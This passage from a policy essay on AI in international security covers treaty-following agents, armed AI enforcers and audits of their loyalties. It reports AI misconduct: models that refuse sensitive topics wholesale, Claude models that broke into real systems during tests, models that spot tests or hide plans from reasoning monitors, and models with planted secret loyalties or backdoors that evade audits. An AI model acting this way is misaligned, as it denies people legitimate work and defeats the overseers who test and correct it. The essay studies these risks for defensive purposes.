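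3. It weighs the possible interpretations. Interference might mean causing a disruption, in which case a probe that changes nothing is allowed. Or it might include any unauthorised access. The preamble says that the two states want to stop fearing attacks on their power supplies. This favours the broader meaning, because a list of controls that respond to outsiders is mainly useful for an attack. If the text doesn't settle the matter, the agent can consult other international law or the rulings of a tribunal set up by the treaty.
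4. It estimates the chance of a breach and compares this with the agreed tolerance. Here it puts the chance at 80 percent, far above the limit of 5 percent.
5. It refuses, and may suggest a lawful alternative such as studying published maps of the grid. If the risk had been below 5 percent, it would have gone ahead.

Much depends on how much risk of a violation the agent tolerates. An agent that refused whenever it had the slightest doubt would be useless for a lot of government work, but small risks add up. If a state gives 20 unrelated orders that each carry a 5 percent risk of violating the treaty, the chance of at least one violation is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 percent.

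How strictly AI agents should obey domestic law is also disputed. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that perfect obedience is probably the wrong aim for many laws, since people resent perfect enforcement even of rules they support, such as traffic laws. The case for strict obedience is stronger for a treaty meant to prevent a war between great powers.

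A full legal analysis of every step an agent takes would be slow and expensive. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could use rules of thumb to decide when a question needs full analysis, reuse the reasoning of other agents that faced similar cases, or consult specialised legal agents.

### Which text binds, and who interprets it

A treaty written for AI agents could be much longer than an ordinary one, because agents can search long documents quickly. It could name individual military bases, undersea cables and data centres, and settle many doubtful cases in advance. States would still have to agree on all that detail.

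Maas and Olasunkanmi treat the treaty's text as a constraint on the agent's design and do not propose making the agent a legal person with its own duties. This leaves a possible loophole, because a sophisticated agent might conclude that a treaty between states does not bind it, just as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty places no direct obligations on private citizens. The simplest remedy is to specify in the treaty which agents it covers.

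Unless the treaty has its own rules of interpretation, agents would follow those in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under the convention, interpreters must give words their ordinary meaning, in good faith and in light of the treaty's context and purpose. They must also consider how the parties have applied the treaty since signing it. A state could exploit this by flooding the internet with false accounts of what the parties have done. A pro-Russian network called Pravda has produced as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite tests in which leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives at least 33 percent of the time. To prevent such manipulation, agents could rely only on records that the treaty's parties had authenticated.

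Agents may also favour their own side. Government lawyers often look for any defensible interpretation that suits their client, and states may want the same from their agents. In the example, the leader's agents might adopt the narrow meaning of "interference" while the rival's agents adopt the broad one. The leader's agents would then probe the rival's grid, but the rival's agents would not probe the leader's. A tribunal could settle such disagreements and rule on hypothetical cases before they arose.

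International law has not settled whether an AI agent's acts would count as the state's. The main reference is a set of articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. According to its commentary, an act of a state must involve some action or omission by a human being. Maas and Olasunkanmi think an AI agent's acts could meet this requirement, because officials instruct the agents, the agents can't run without the state's computing, and the state can switch them off. The treaty could remove the doubt by making each state responsible for its own agents. A state could then no longer excuse a violation by saying that nobody ordered it, but the victim would still have to show whose agent was responsible.

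### How well models reason about law

In *GenAI as an International Lawyer*, Charlotin and Ridi (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o in the Jessup competition, in which law students argue an invented dispute between states. With little human help, the models wrote ten complete memorials, the long written arguments that teams submit. The organisers agreed to mix these in with the students' work, and the judges did not know which were which. The AI memorials consistently received average to superior scores, and a few got near-perfect marks. But the judges' comments revealed factual errors, invented citations and superficial legal analysis.

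A treaty-following agent has to decide whether its own side is wrong, which is closer to judging than to competing in a moot court, where competitors argue for an assigned side. In a test that Maas and Olasunkanmi describe, GPT-4o decided a simulated appeal in an international war-crimes case. Precedents strongly affected its decisions, but sympathetic portrayals of the defendant did not. Students had shown the same pattern, unlike professional judges. Indifference to sympathy may be useful in a treaty-following agent, since a state that wants an exception will usually have a moving reason for it. Reliance on precedent would help less, because a new treaty on AI would have few precedents.

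Deeks and Hollis (2025), in *Large Language Models and International Law*, found a gap between the method models describe and what they do. They questioned ChatGPT and Meta AI about customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states. To show that such a rule exists, a lawyer needs evidence that states generally follow it and do so because they believe the law requires it. ChatGPT explained this correctly and said it used this method. It also named ten countries in the Global South that supposedly accept responsibility for armed groups and other outsiders they control. When they asked for sources, ChatGPT cited a single report for all ten, about the treatment of gay, bisexual and transgender people in Africa. The report contained no evidence of the countries' positions.

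Customary law is a hard test because the evidence is scattered through speeches, court cases and diplomatic records. An agent given the treaty text has an easier task. The models in these three studies are also old. O'Keefe and colleagues note in their workshop report that GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a widely used test of legal reasoning. GPT-3.5 earned at best a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025.

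A model's written reasoning may still differ from how it reached its conclusion, so better answers do not solve the problem that Deeks and Hollis identified. In some experiments, developers penalised models for planning misbehaviour in their written reasoning, and the models learned to leave the plans out. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that states might accept that they can't verify an agent's reasoning, and test agents until both sides are satisfied with the agents' conclusions. People can't directly observe how a human judge reaches a decision either. But an agent might behave well only when it detects a test, and states can test only the situations they think of.

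### Whether models obey the law they know

A model that can state a rule may still break it, but some early results looked encouraging. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help violating the laws of war, for example by targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 percent of the prompts, and GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more than 98 percent.

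These prompts openly asked for illegal acts, but in practice an agent may choose an illegal step itself. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) put GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in command during 90 simulated conflicts. All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. GPT-4o had refused nearly all the illegal prompts in the first study, but those refusals poorly predicted its conduct in the simulations.

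*WARBENCH* (2026) used 136 scenarios to measure models' compliance with the law of armed conflict. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92.0 percent, while Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on portable devices, scored 31.0 percent. Even the best models sometimes misjudged whether the expected harm to civilians was out of proportion to the military gain. Models that refused more often did not comply better when they did answer. Some refusals reflected only the sensitivity of the subject, since the leading companies' models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict.

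Agents did much worse with a more mundane rule, websites' bans on automated copying. *ScrapeBench* (2026) found that agents obeyed these bans less than 5 percent of the time when their instructions neither encouraged nor discouraged compliance. Developers who trained agents to follow a treaty could expect better results, but this is strong evidence that agents won't follow legal limits by default.

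Even a very reliable agent would make many mistakes at the scale a government might use it. An agent that faced 1,000 treaty questions a year and answered 99 percent correctly would still get ten wrong. An official could also keep rewording a forbidden order until the agent accepted it, because small changes in wording can change a model's legal conclusions. If each new wording had an independent one in ten chance of getting through, an official who tried 22 wordings would have about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Agents would therefore need to keep a record of refused orders and scrutinize reworded versions more closely.

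### Respect for sovereignty in a model's specification

A weaker version of the idea needs no treaty. AI companies publish specifications, sometimes called constitutions, that describe how their models should behave, and they train the models to follow them. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to the specifications of American models. The United States has already promised to respect it in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China.

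They think the clause would send a useful signal even if Americans could easily get around it, and a stronger one if removing it required a formal process. Removing it openly would be embarrassing, but the embarrassment would deter a dominant state no more than that of breaking any other public promise.

A treaty could also be much more precise than a company's specification. A clause on "sovereignty" in a specification might or might not rule out spying, economic sanctions or messages aimed at foreign voters, and there is no tribunal to decide. The leading state could also rewrite the clause without asking anyone, or order a version without it for its armed forces.

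In the most ambitious version, every American AI system would refuse to help violate another state's sovereignty, whoever gave the order. This would be a foreclosure guarantee if it worked, and the refusal would have to carry over to each new generation of models. Patell and Guest doubt that developers could build such systems. They also warn that a technique for making good principles permanent in AI systems could do the same for bad ones.

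### Retrained models and false briefings

The leader holds the weights of its own agents, so it could cheaply train away their refusals. It could also show inspectors a treaty-following agent and run a different one on a secret military network. The rival would still need evidence that the leader was using the approved weights, and a way to look for undeclared data centres. Treaty-following agents therefore can't replace the hardware checks described earlier.

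But they could make those checks more useful. If both states had tested the approved model and trusted its refusals, inspectors would have far fewer answers to judge. Maas and Olasunkanmi also suggest that agents could connect regularly to a certified server, which would compare a random sample of their legal judgements with those of a third party's AI. The leader would have to reveal some of its agents' work to the server, so the server would need strong protection against leaks.

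Even an unaltered agent can be deceived. The official in the example could tell it that the power grid was in the leader's own country and that the grid's operator had requested a security test. If that were true, the agent should go ahead. The hash of its weights would still match the approved one, and its notes would show careful legal reasoning. Agents could check such claims, for instance by looking up who owns the network addresses, but a state controls much of what agents on its own networks can see. The treaty could require agents to refuse whenever they can't confirm an important fact, but this would block some honest work.

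Retraining or deceiving an agent at least requires a person to decide to cheat. A state's leader could no longer plausibly claim that an agent broke the treaty on its own initiative, and the people involved might reveal the cheating.

### Forbidden work done elsewhere

A state could give the forbidden work to agents that the treaty doesn't cover, such as those run by another ministry or a private contractor. To prevent this, states could extend the treaty to every agent that operates from their territory and pass laws that bind private companies. Maas and Olasunkanmi also suggest using treaty-following agents to police private ones. Wider coverage closes more loopholes but gives the rival many more agents to check.

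Splitting the work among several agents is harder to prevent. One agent could identify the equipment that the rival's power stations use, a second could search that type of equipment for flaws, and a third could write software to exploit them. Each might judge its own part lawful. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that even agents that foresee the illegal result may each decide that only another agent's step is illegal. The treaty could require every agent to consider the purpose of the whole project, but an agent that sees only one part may not know that purpose.

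The state could also leave the last step to human hackers, as states do now. Treaty-following agents would restrain a government more as AI took over more of its work and fewer people knew how to do that work without AI.

### Harmless research that produces weapons

Patell and Guest argue that AI-accelerated science will produce inventions with military uses, and that the leading state could use these inventions against its rivals without further help from AI. This problem remains even if every agent is honest, properly informed and covered by the treaty.

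Suppose a treaty forbids agents from helping to defeat another state's nuclear deterrent. For a year, the leader's agents improve underwater microphones for studying whales, batteries for research drones, and software that picks out faint sounds from noise. The agents don't refuse any of this work, because none of their orders mention submarines. By the end of the year, the leader's navy may have most of what it needs to find the rival's missile submarines.

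The treaty could require agents to refuse any research that might contribute to such a weapon. Patell and Guest think that limits this broad might be too hard to build, and might be unacceptable because they would also block a lot of useful science. A narrower rule could forbid only the later steps, such as tuning the software to the sound of a particular submarine. This would help if those steps were too hard for naval engineers to do without AI, but would otherwise do little.

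A treaty can also require agents to do things. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could carry out a state's promise to share the benefits of AI, and point out that the recipients would soon notice if regular transfers stopped. The leader's agents could be instructed to send the rival every result in certain fields, including underwater sound, so that the rival could start work on quieter submarines. This would slow the shift in power, but the leader would give away part of its advantage, and the rival might lack the factories or time to use what it received.

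## An AI that enforces the bargain between rivals

A treaty-following agent would still belong to its own government, which could retrain it or lie to it. In a more ambitious proposal, rival states would jointly build an AI system that neither controls alone, give it weapons, and let it detect and punish breaches of their agreement. Supporters compare this AI enforcer to a government. Strangers can sign a contract because they know their government will punish whoever breaks it, but rival powers have never trusted any institution with enough force to do the same for treaties.

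The fullest version of the argument, from 2026, builds on a suggestion by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, that AI could end "Thucydides traps". These are rivalries in which one power goes to war because it fears the other will overtake it, as Sparta did with Athens. The argument has four premises.

1. An AI could keep to a fixed set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can promise.
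2. AI systems could work out the deal and check that both sides had built the enforcer honestly.
3. Political leaders would trust it, because by then they would already rely on AI to run their armies and economies.
4. The deal would only have to be better than war or defeat.

### Earlier versions and the comparison with government

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) observed that the United States has a single government with a monopoly on military development, and suggested that a world government with a similar monopoly would make arms races unnecessary. It also quoted the physicist Mark Gubrud's warning that a world government could become a global tyranny.

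Shulman and Armstrong suggested around 2010 that if early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage, those powers might use them to enforce safety rules and slow later steps in AI development. Those powers would control the enforcer, so it would do little for a rival that fears them. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes a shared enforcer. Groups that disagree about what they want could agree on a compromise, design AI systems to pursue it, and arm those systems to enforce it. The paper presents this as a possible solution to Fearon's commitment problem.

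States have sometimes created an authority over themselves. The American states gave control of their main military forces to a federal government, and members of the European Union gave up some of their sovereignty in return for rules that bind them all. Neither case closely resembles a bargain between the United States and China. The American states fought a civil war over whether they could leave. The European Union has no army, and its members mostly obey its courts without the threat of force, perhaps because they don't expect to invade each other.

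### Keeping the same rules

Storing the rules is easy because computers can detect and correct copying errors, and a local disaster would not destroy all the copies if they were kept in many places. But an AI enforcer would have to keep learning about new weapons and new ways to cheat, and its aims might change as it learned.

The remedies Forethought suggests include regularly resetting the institution's AI systems to a tested state. For a difficult case, the institution could also start an unaltered copy of the original AI and tell it only what it needed to know. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain what the US Constitution means.

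The institution could also ask many copies of the AI with different experiences and follow the majority. If each copy had a 5 percent chance of misjudging a case, independently of the others, most of 11 copies would misjudge it about six times in a million. But copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, so the real risk could be much higher.

Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could probably get rid of almost all such drift if it chose to, though they are less sure of this than of its ability to store the rules. They also assume that developers can give an AI the intended aims, which they acknowledge is unsolved. The first premise therefore depends on progress in alignment, and rivals would need some way to check the enforcer's aims.

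### Working out the deal

Two states can reach a deal even if they want the same indivisible thing. Suppose it is worth 10 units to each state, war would do 1 unit of damage to each, and the leading state would have a 70% chance of winning. War is then worth 6 on average to the leading state and 2 to its rival. A lottery with the same odds is worth 7 and 3, so both prefer it. The loser would be tempted to fight anyway once it knew the result, so the lottery needs an enforcer.

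The states must also agree on each side's odds of winning a war, which is difficult when each hides its strength. An AI could in principle examine the forces both sides keep secret and reveal only its estimate of who would win. The AI would then address private information, Fearon's other main cause of war, as well as the commitment problem.

A government might still forbid its AI systems from bargaining, although its leaders could negotiate directly or use different systems. The lottery also fails if a state values its rival's losses for their own sake, because that state then sees a benefit in destruction that both sides would normally want to avoid. Supporters consider this unlikely. They also argue that the deal doesn't need perfect verification, since both sides may accept some risk of being cheated if the alternative is bad enough.

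### Persuading leaders to hand over weapons

Supporters expect leaders to get used to the idea as AI takes over more military and economic work. Systems a president already trusts would explain why the deal was good, and might later help enforce it.

This is the least convincing premise. A president can replace an AI that plans supply routes badly, but the enforcer would be useful only if the president could not replace or overrule it. A state that trusts its own AI also won't necessarily trust one that a rival helped build.

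Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours international controls on AI because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts and officials would make the United States comply. An enforcer that applied the same penalties to both countries would address this complaint better than an ordinary treaty. But anyone who expects China to cheat on a treaty will probably expect it to tamper with the enforcer too.

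### Better than war, and better than other agreements

Take the two states from the opening example, which share a prize worth 10 and would each get 4 by fighting now. An enforcer could guarantee an even split, worth 5 to each, but there is some chance $q$ that it fails and leaves both with nothing. Each state should accept if

$$5(1-q) > 4$$

This holds for any risk of failure below 20 percent. But failure might be much worse than getting nothing, for example if the enforcer used its weapons against both countries. If each state would then lose 20, the condition becomes $5(1-q) - 20q > 4$, and the risk must be below 4 percent.

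States have options besides war. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research, with verification because the parties don't trust each other. If an agreement like this were worth 4.5 to each state, an enforcer whose failure would leave both with nothing would be the better choice only if its risk of failure were below 10 percent.

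But ordinary agreements are often weak. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight. Ted Greenwood, quoted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, concluded in 1986 that no arms control agreement had held back a technological change that the United States wanted and could pursue while the agreement lasted. If AI treaties did no better, an AI enforcer could be worth considerable risk.

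### Building an enforcer in steps

MacAskill describes how a single dominant power could make an AI enforce a constitution, and suggests that two countries could do much the same with a treaty. They would train an AI to understand the treaty and aim to enforce it. They would then give it the means to do so, store copies of its weights in several places, and use the original version to check later ones. The two countries' existing AI systems could train the enforcer together and inspect each other's weights, or the countries could hold the weights in joint custody.

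Neither country would have to disarm first, because both would give the enforcer the same fraction of their forces at every step. If the leader started with 60 percent of their combined military strength and the rival with 40 percent, their remaining forces would stay in that ratio.

| Fraction handed over | Leader | Rival | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| One tenth | 54 | 36 | 10 |
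| One sixth | 50 | 33 | 17 |
| Three eighths | 37.5 | 25 | 37.5 |

If the enforcer sides with whichever state is attacked, the rival gets safer with every step. Once both states have handed over a tenth of their power in the first step, the leader would face 46 instead of 40 if it attacked. After they have handed over a sixth, the rival and the enforcer together match the leader, and after three eighths the enforcer matches it alone. But if the leader has secretly kept control of the enforcer, the first step leaves the rival with 36 against 64, which is worse than the original 40 against 60. Taking small steps limits this loss but doesn't eliminate it.

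Supporters expect small agreements to grow into larger ones, perhaps very quickly, because each side would rather settle the balance of power than leave it open to challenge. Forethought adds that the parties could start with an institution designed to last a few decades and make it more durable as they gained experience. Even the small agreements are at an early stage. The Institute for Progress proposes first steps that would be useful but are a long way from arming an AI. It recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify them.

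### What it would have to control

An enforcer with a fixed arsenal would soon be too weak to punish a leading state that kept growing. In the table's last row, the leading state could overpower the enforcer by doubling its forces. Governments avoid this problem by taxing their citizens, and an enforcer would similarly need a share of each state's new weapons and computing power.

The enforcing AI could manage with fewer weapons if it also controlled how the states used theirs. For an AI-enforced treaty, MacAskill would require proof that every military and police AI and robot in both countries was loyal to the treaty. In the constitutional version, these systems would follow the central AI's rulings in disputes and watch for attempts to build disloyal robots. If a state then ordered a forbidden attack, its own forces would refuse. This would work only if the armies had become highly automated,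 because human soldiers with older weapons could still obey the order.

Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant AI institution would have to stop others from building weapons that could defeat it and from escaping its reach, for example into space. It might also have to ban AI systems more capable than its own, since it might not understand what they were doing. A leading state would find this ban especially hard to accept, because its lead comes from having better AI.

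The surveillance could be expensive. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme version in which a loyal AI constantly watches each person. They estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power similar to a human brain's. At that price, watching 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. They expect computing to become much cheaper and think far less surveillance would probably be enough. A treaty enforcer could concentrate on places such as arms factories and large data centres.

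### Striking or winning before the deal

In comments on the 2026 argument, critics question whether a deal would come in time. As the stakes rise, a government may find the chance of losing intolerable and attack. One critic asks for reasons to expect AI to ease cooperation faster than it increases the danger of one side taking everything.

Supporters reply that higher stakes also give governments more reason to negotiate, and that a state falling behind can bargain or make threats while it still has the power to. They think the enforcer might not need superhuman intelligence, since a vast number of trustworthy AI systems at about human level might be enough. But they don't know when such a deal would become possible, and they concede that one state might gain a decisive advantage first.

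The critics' question therefore remains open. It matters because the rival in the opening example attacks this year, and the prospect of an enforcer in five years would not stop it. Some simpler arrangement would have to keep the peace until then.

The state leading in AI also has to want the deal. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, if a large lead in AI gives a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader has no incentive to take part even in monitoring. It would have even less reason to arm an enforcer against itself. As with chips that enforce rules, the leader would probably have to sign while the race was still close.

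### Who gains from the bargain

Each side's share would depend on how well it could have done in a war at the time of signing. States without powerful AI or weapons might have no say, although the enforcer would rule them too. The people who make the enforcer might not even represent their own countries. If the negotiating AI systems are loyal to individual leaders, a few of those leaders could agree to divide the world among themselves and use the enforcer to keep everyone else out of power.

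*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a fictional scenario, includes a more extreme case. As a commenter describes it, an AI called Consensus-1 rules the Earth and uses robotic police to enforce a treaty. The treaty lets one AI system use up to 25 percent of the resources in space and another up to 50 percent, leaving the rest for humans to distribute.

Involving more countries could help, because several governments writing the enforcer's rules together would be less likely to produce an AI loyal to one head of state. One supportive commenter is more optimistic about deals in general, arguing that agreements would let people choose what kind of future they want, so fewer things would disappear merely because they were bad at competing. That would benefit everyone whose interests the agreement protects, but people with nothing to bargain with might still depend on the generosity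 of those who have bargaining power.

### An enforcer that nobody can remove

Finnveden and colleagues think that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up and armed such an institution, it could pursue its aims for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Past rulers who sought permanence failed partly because they died or foreign armies intervened. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of most Egyptian gods, but the old religion returned after his death. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell to foreign armies after 12 years. An AI enforcer need not die, and if it controlled the world's weapons, nobody could invade, so even a cruel or mistaken rule could last indefinitely.

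One remedy is to lock in only the procedure for changing the rules, such as a vote. The enforcer would prevent coups and conquest but accept any change that followed the procedure. Its makers would still have to decide who could vote, and they might protect their own position.

The agreement could also be temporary. *How to make the future better* gives the example of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and those agreements took effect four years later. The *AI 2040* plan also aims to keep its slowdown reversible, as Rodriguez and Cox explain in a video about it.

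But a treaty that expires can bring back the commitment problem. Suppose the two states in the opening example split the prize evenly for $T$ years, after which the leader is strong enough to take everything. The agreement is worth $5(1-0.9^T)$ to the rival, which can get 4 by fighting now, so it should accept only if the agreement lasts at least 16 years. If the agreement lasted nine years, the rival would need about 65 percent of the prize during those years. A temporary enforcer can therefore prevent this war, but a short trial would require larger concessions from the leader.

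States could instead keep the power to shut the enforcer down. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes an international body that controls computing power and AI models, while states keep collective off-switches in case the body becomes tyrannical. If either state could use the switch alone, the leader could turn off the enforcer just before attacking. If both had to agree, the leader could not do this, but it could stop the rival from shutting down an enforcer that had begun to favour the leader.

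## Verifying the loyalties of an AI enforcer

A rival that lets an AI enforcer control weapons has to know whose side the enforcer will take. Testing how well it finds hidden missiles and interprets the treaty doesn't settle this. If an enforcer secretly serves the leader, a more competent one is more dangerous to the rival, because it will probably also be better at hiding its loyalty.

The leader also worries that the enforcer is secretly loyal to the rival. But the rival usually has more to fear, because the leader can hide a loyalty with better AI than the rival has to look for one.

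### How an enforcer could be partial

The enforcer's makers might have built it to favour them, which *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) calls a secret loyalty. A secretly loyal model would look for chances to help its master in many kinds of situations, without waiting for a signal. Banerjee and Aarne judged that existing models could not yet scheme for someone in this way, but that models might soon be able to. They also worry that the master could be a company executive rather than a government, because executives can often override security controls and explain away unusual access.

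A saboteur could instead plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when it encounters a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that works normally until it detects a specific marking, and then fails to attack. Saboteurs may not need access to the developer's computers. In 2025 a security researcher put malicious text in public code that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which later let users bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic researchers found that they could plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes with 250 malicious documents.

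An enforcer might also have aims that nobody intended. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards for the tests, and a mistake in an outside tester's setup had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents partly on poor security and partly on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An enforcer with these faults might shut down a country's hospitals while searching for a hidden data centre.

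Even an honest enforcer is no protection if someone replaces it with a different model after the inspectors leave.

### Fair in every test, partial in one crisis

Suppose the leader and its rival test an enforcer on 10,000 invented incidents. The leader breaks the treaty in half of them and the rival in the other half. The enforcer rules correctly every time, and equally quickly whichever country is at fault. But someone has trained it so that if the rival's early-warning satellites fail while the leader's missile crews are on alert, it will attribute the failure to a solar storm and wait six hours for more data.

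Two years later, the leader jams the satellites. The enforcer waits, and within six hours the leader has destroyed the rival's missiles. The enforcer never openly took the leader's side, so investigators may be unable to tell whether it betrayed the rival or just misjudged the situation.

By the $3/n$ rule, 10,000 fair rulings suggest that the enforcer is partial in less than 0.03 percent of incidents like those in the tests. This is good evidence about ordinary disputes but very weak evidence about the crisis. If only one in 100,000 possible test incidents would set off the hidden behaviour, the 10,000 tests had about a 10 percent chance of including even one. Random checks work better in a data centre, where a state usually has to cheat many times to gain much, whereas a single partial ruling by an enforcer could decide a war.

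### What inspectors would need to see

More revealing methods of checking generally need more access, which puts more secrets at risk.

| Method | Access it needs | Secrets it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Permission to question the model | The test questions, and some of what the enforcer can do |
| Audits with the weights | A copy of the model that auditors can alter | The model itself, including flaws that a state could exploit |
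| Interpretability | The weights, and the model's internal activity as it runs | The same, and any intelligence the model is analysing |
| Inspection of training | Data, code, logs and saved versions of the model | The developer's methods and private data |
| Joint training | Shared staff, software and chips | Much of what each side knows about building such models |

### Questioning the model

Behavioural tests can reveal a general bias. Banerjee and Aarne consider a broad political slant the least worrying kind of tampering, because evaluators can find it by asking enough political questions. Inspectors could test an AI enforcer by presenting each incident twice, with the two countries' roles swapped, and comparing the rulings.

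A narrow loyalty is much harder to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts, such as sabotage, that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views favouring that politician. The models did so in about 70 percent of conversations with such users, and in at most 1 percent of conversations involving a different politician.

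Lamerton and Roger then tried to expose the loyalty with five questioning techniques. When the questions didn't name the politician, none of the techniques worked, even if the questioner knew what kind of user would set off the behaviour. When the questions did name the politician, the highest detection rate was 17 percent. An AI agent that held its own conversations with the models couldn't reliably tell them from ordinary models either. Each detection rate for the five techniques is based on only 30 answers, so the true rate could be as high as 10 percent even where the measured rate was zero.

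A rival can guess whom a disloyal enforcer would serve, which gives it an advantage over a questioner who knows nothing. In a further test, Lamerton and Roger used both the politician's name and the circumstances. The middle-sized model gave loyal answers 18 percent of the time for its own politician, compared with 4 to 8 percent for four others. Comparing politicians in this way is similar to swapping the countries' roles. The comparison is essential because, in another test, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of conversations before anyone had trained it to be loyal.

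Inspectors could in principle test every plausible master in every plausible situation. Lamerton and Roger consider this too expensive even for a fairly modest list. Testing 10 possible masters in 10,000 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 2 million conversations. A government could probably afford that to avoid a war, but its inspectors would still have to think of including the satellite failure among the situations they test.

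The model may also recognise that it is being tested. In 2025, Anthropic studied this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes said it suspected a test. When the researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes this work as an influence. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* still lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

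An AI enforcer might recognise a test especially easily, because inspectors would struggle to imitate live satellite feeds and control over real weapons. They could instead stage incidents on the working system without warning it, but a staged nuclear crisis might frighten one of the governments into starting a real one.

Inspectors would also have to keep their test questions secret, since a state that knew them could train the enforcer to pass. Harack and colleagues suggest letting both states inspect the testing equipment while keeping the content of the tests hidden.

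### Looking inside the model

Auditors who have a model's weights can retrain a copy, alter it, and record its internal activity. Interpretability researchers try to work out what this activity means, for example by finding patterns that appear when a model is about to deceive someone.

In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four teams with different kinds of access then investigated the model without knowing the aim. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Lamerton and Roger add that interpretability tools could recover the aim, while asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. In a later game, questioning models was not enough to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

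Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts using ordinary conversation, and in 58 percent with the best tool, which used another AI to write many varied prompts.

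The auditor did much worse on the models that had learned best to keep their secret. It averaged 22 percent success on the hardest group, where no tool improved on conversation alone by more than about two percentage points. Interpretability tools helped with some of the easier models but slightly reduced success on the hardest ones. One problem was that the auditor often failed to draw the right conclusion from a useful clue.

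The scoring was also generous, because the auditor could name ten suspected behaviours and succeeded if any of them was right. A list of ten possible hidden aims would be of little use to two nuclear powers relying on an AI enforcer. False confessions are also a danger, since a tool meant to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they didn't have.

Stronger AI auditors may do better than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit. They added each behaviour through narrow extra training, which can leave clearer traces than an aim that develops gradually.

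Results on simple backdoors are more encouraging. Researchers have used fairly basic detectors, which read a model's internal activity, to identify when some backdoored models are misbehaving. Lamerton and Roger say it is still unclear whether this works on models trained to be deceptive in ways that resist detection. They did not try such detectors on their own models.

A detector could run all the time, which suits an AI enforcer better than a single inspection before the enforcer takes control. In the satellite example, the detector might raise the alarm as soon as the enforcer decided to wait. The rival would then have six hours to respond, if it still had enough weapons.

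Developers have become less hopeful about fully explaining how a model works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned to more practical aims that year. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, which now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 18 months. Anthropic has made progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and uses them in its monitoring. But in its December 2026 update, Anthropic said these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

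The same update reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An enforcer's written explanation of a ruling would therefore be weak evidence of why it ruled that way, which is a reason to want better tools soon.

Verifying an AI's loyalties is easier for Anthropic than it would be for two rival governments. Anthropic is mainly looking for unintended faults, and in its August risk report it judges the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment to be low. A rival could not assume the same about an enforcer that the leader helped build.

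Giving auditors the weights could also let their state practise deceiving a copy of the enforcer in private until something worked. Auditors might find a flaw that favoured their own country and keep quiet about it. Audits could take place in a sealed room that releases only a short verdict, as in Cankaya's design. But auditors looking for an unknown loyalty need to follow up on surprises, which is hard if they can see only a verdict.

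### Inspecting the training

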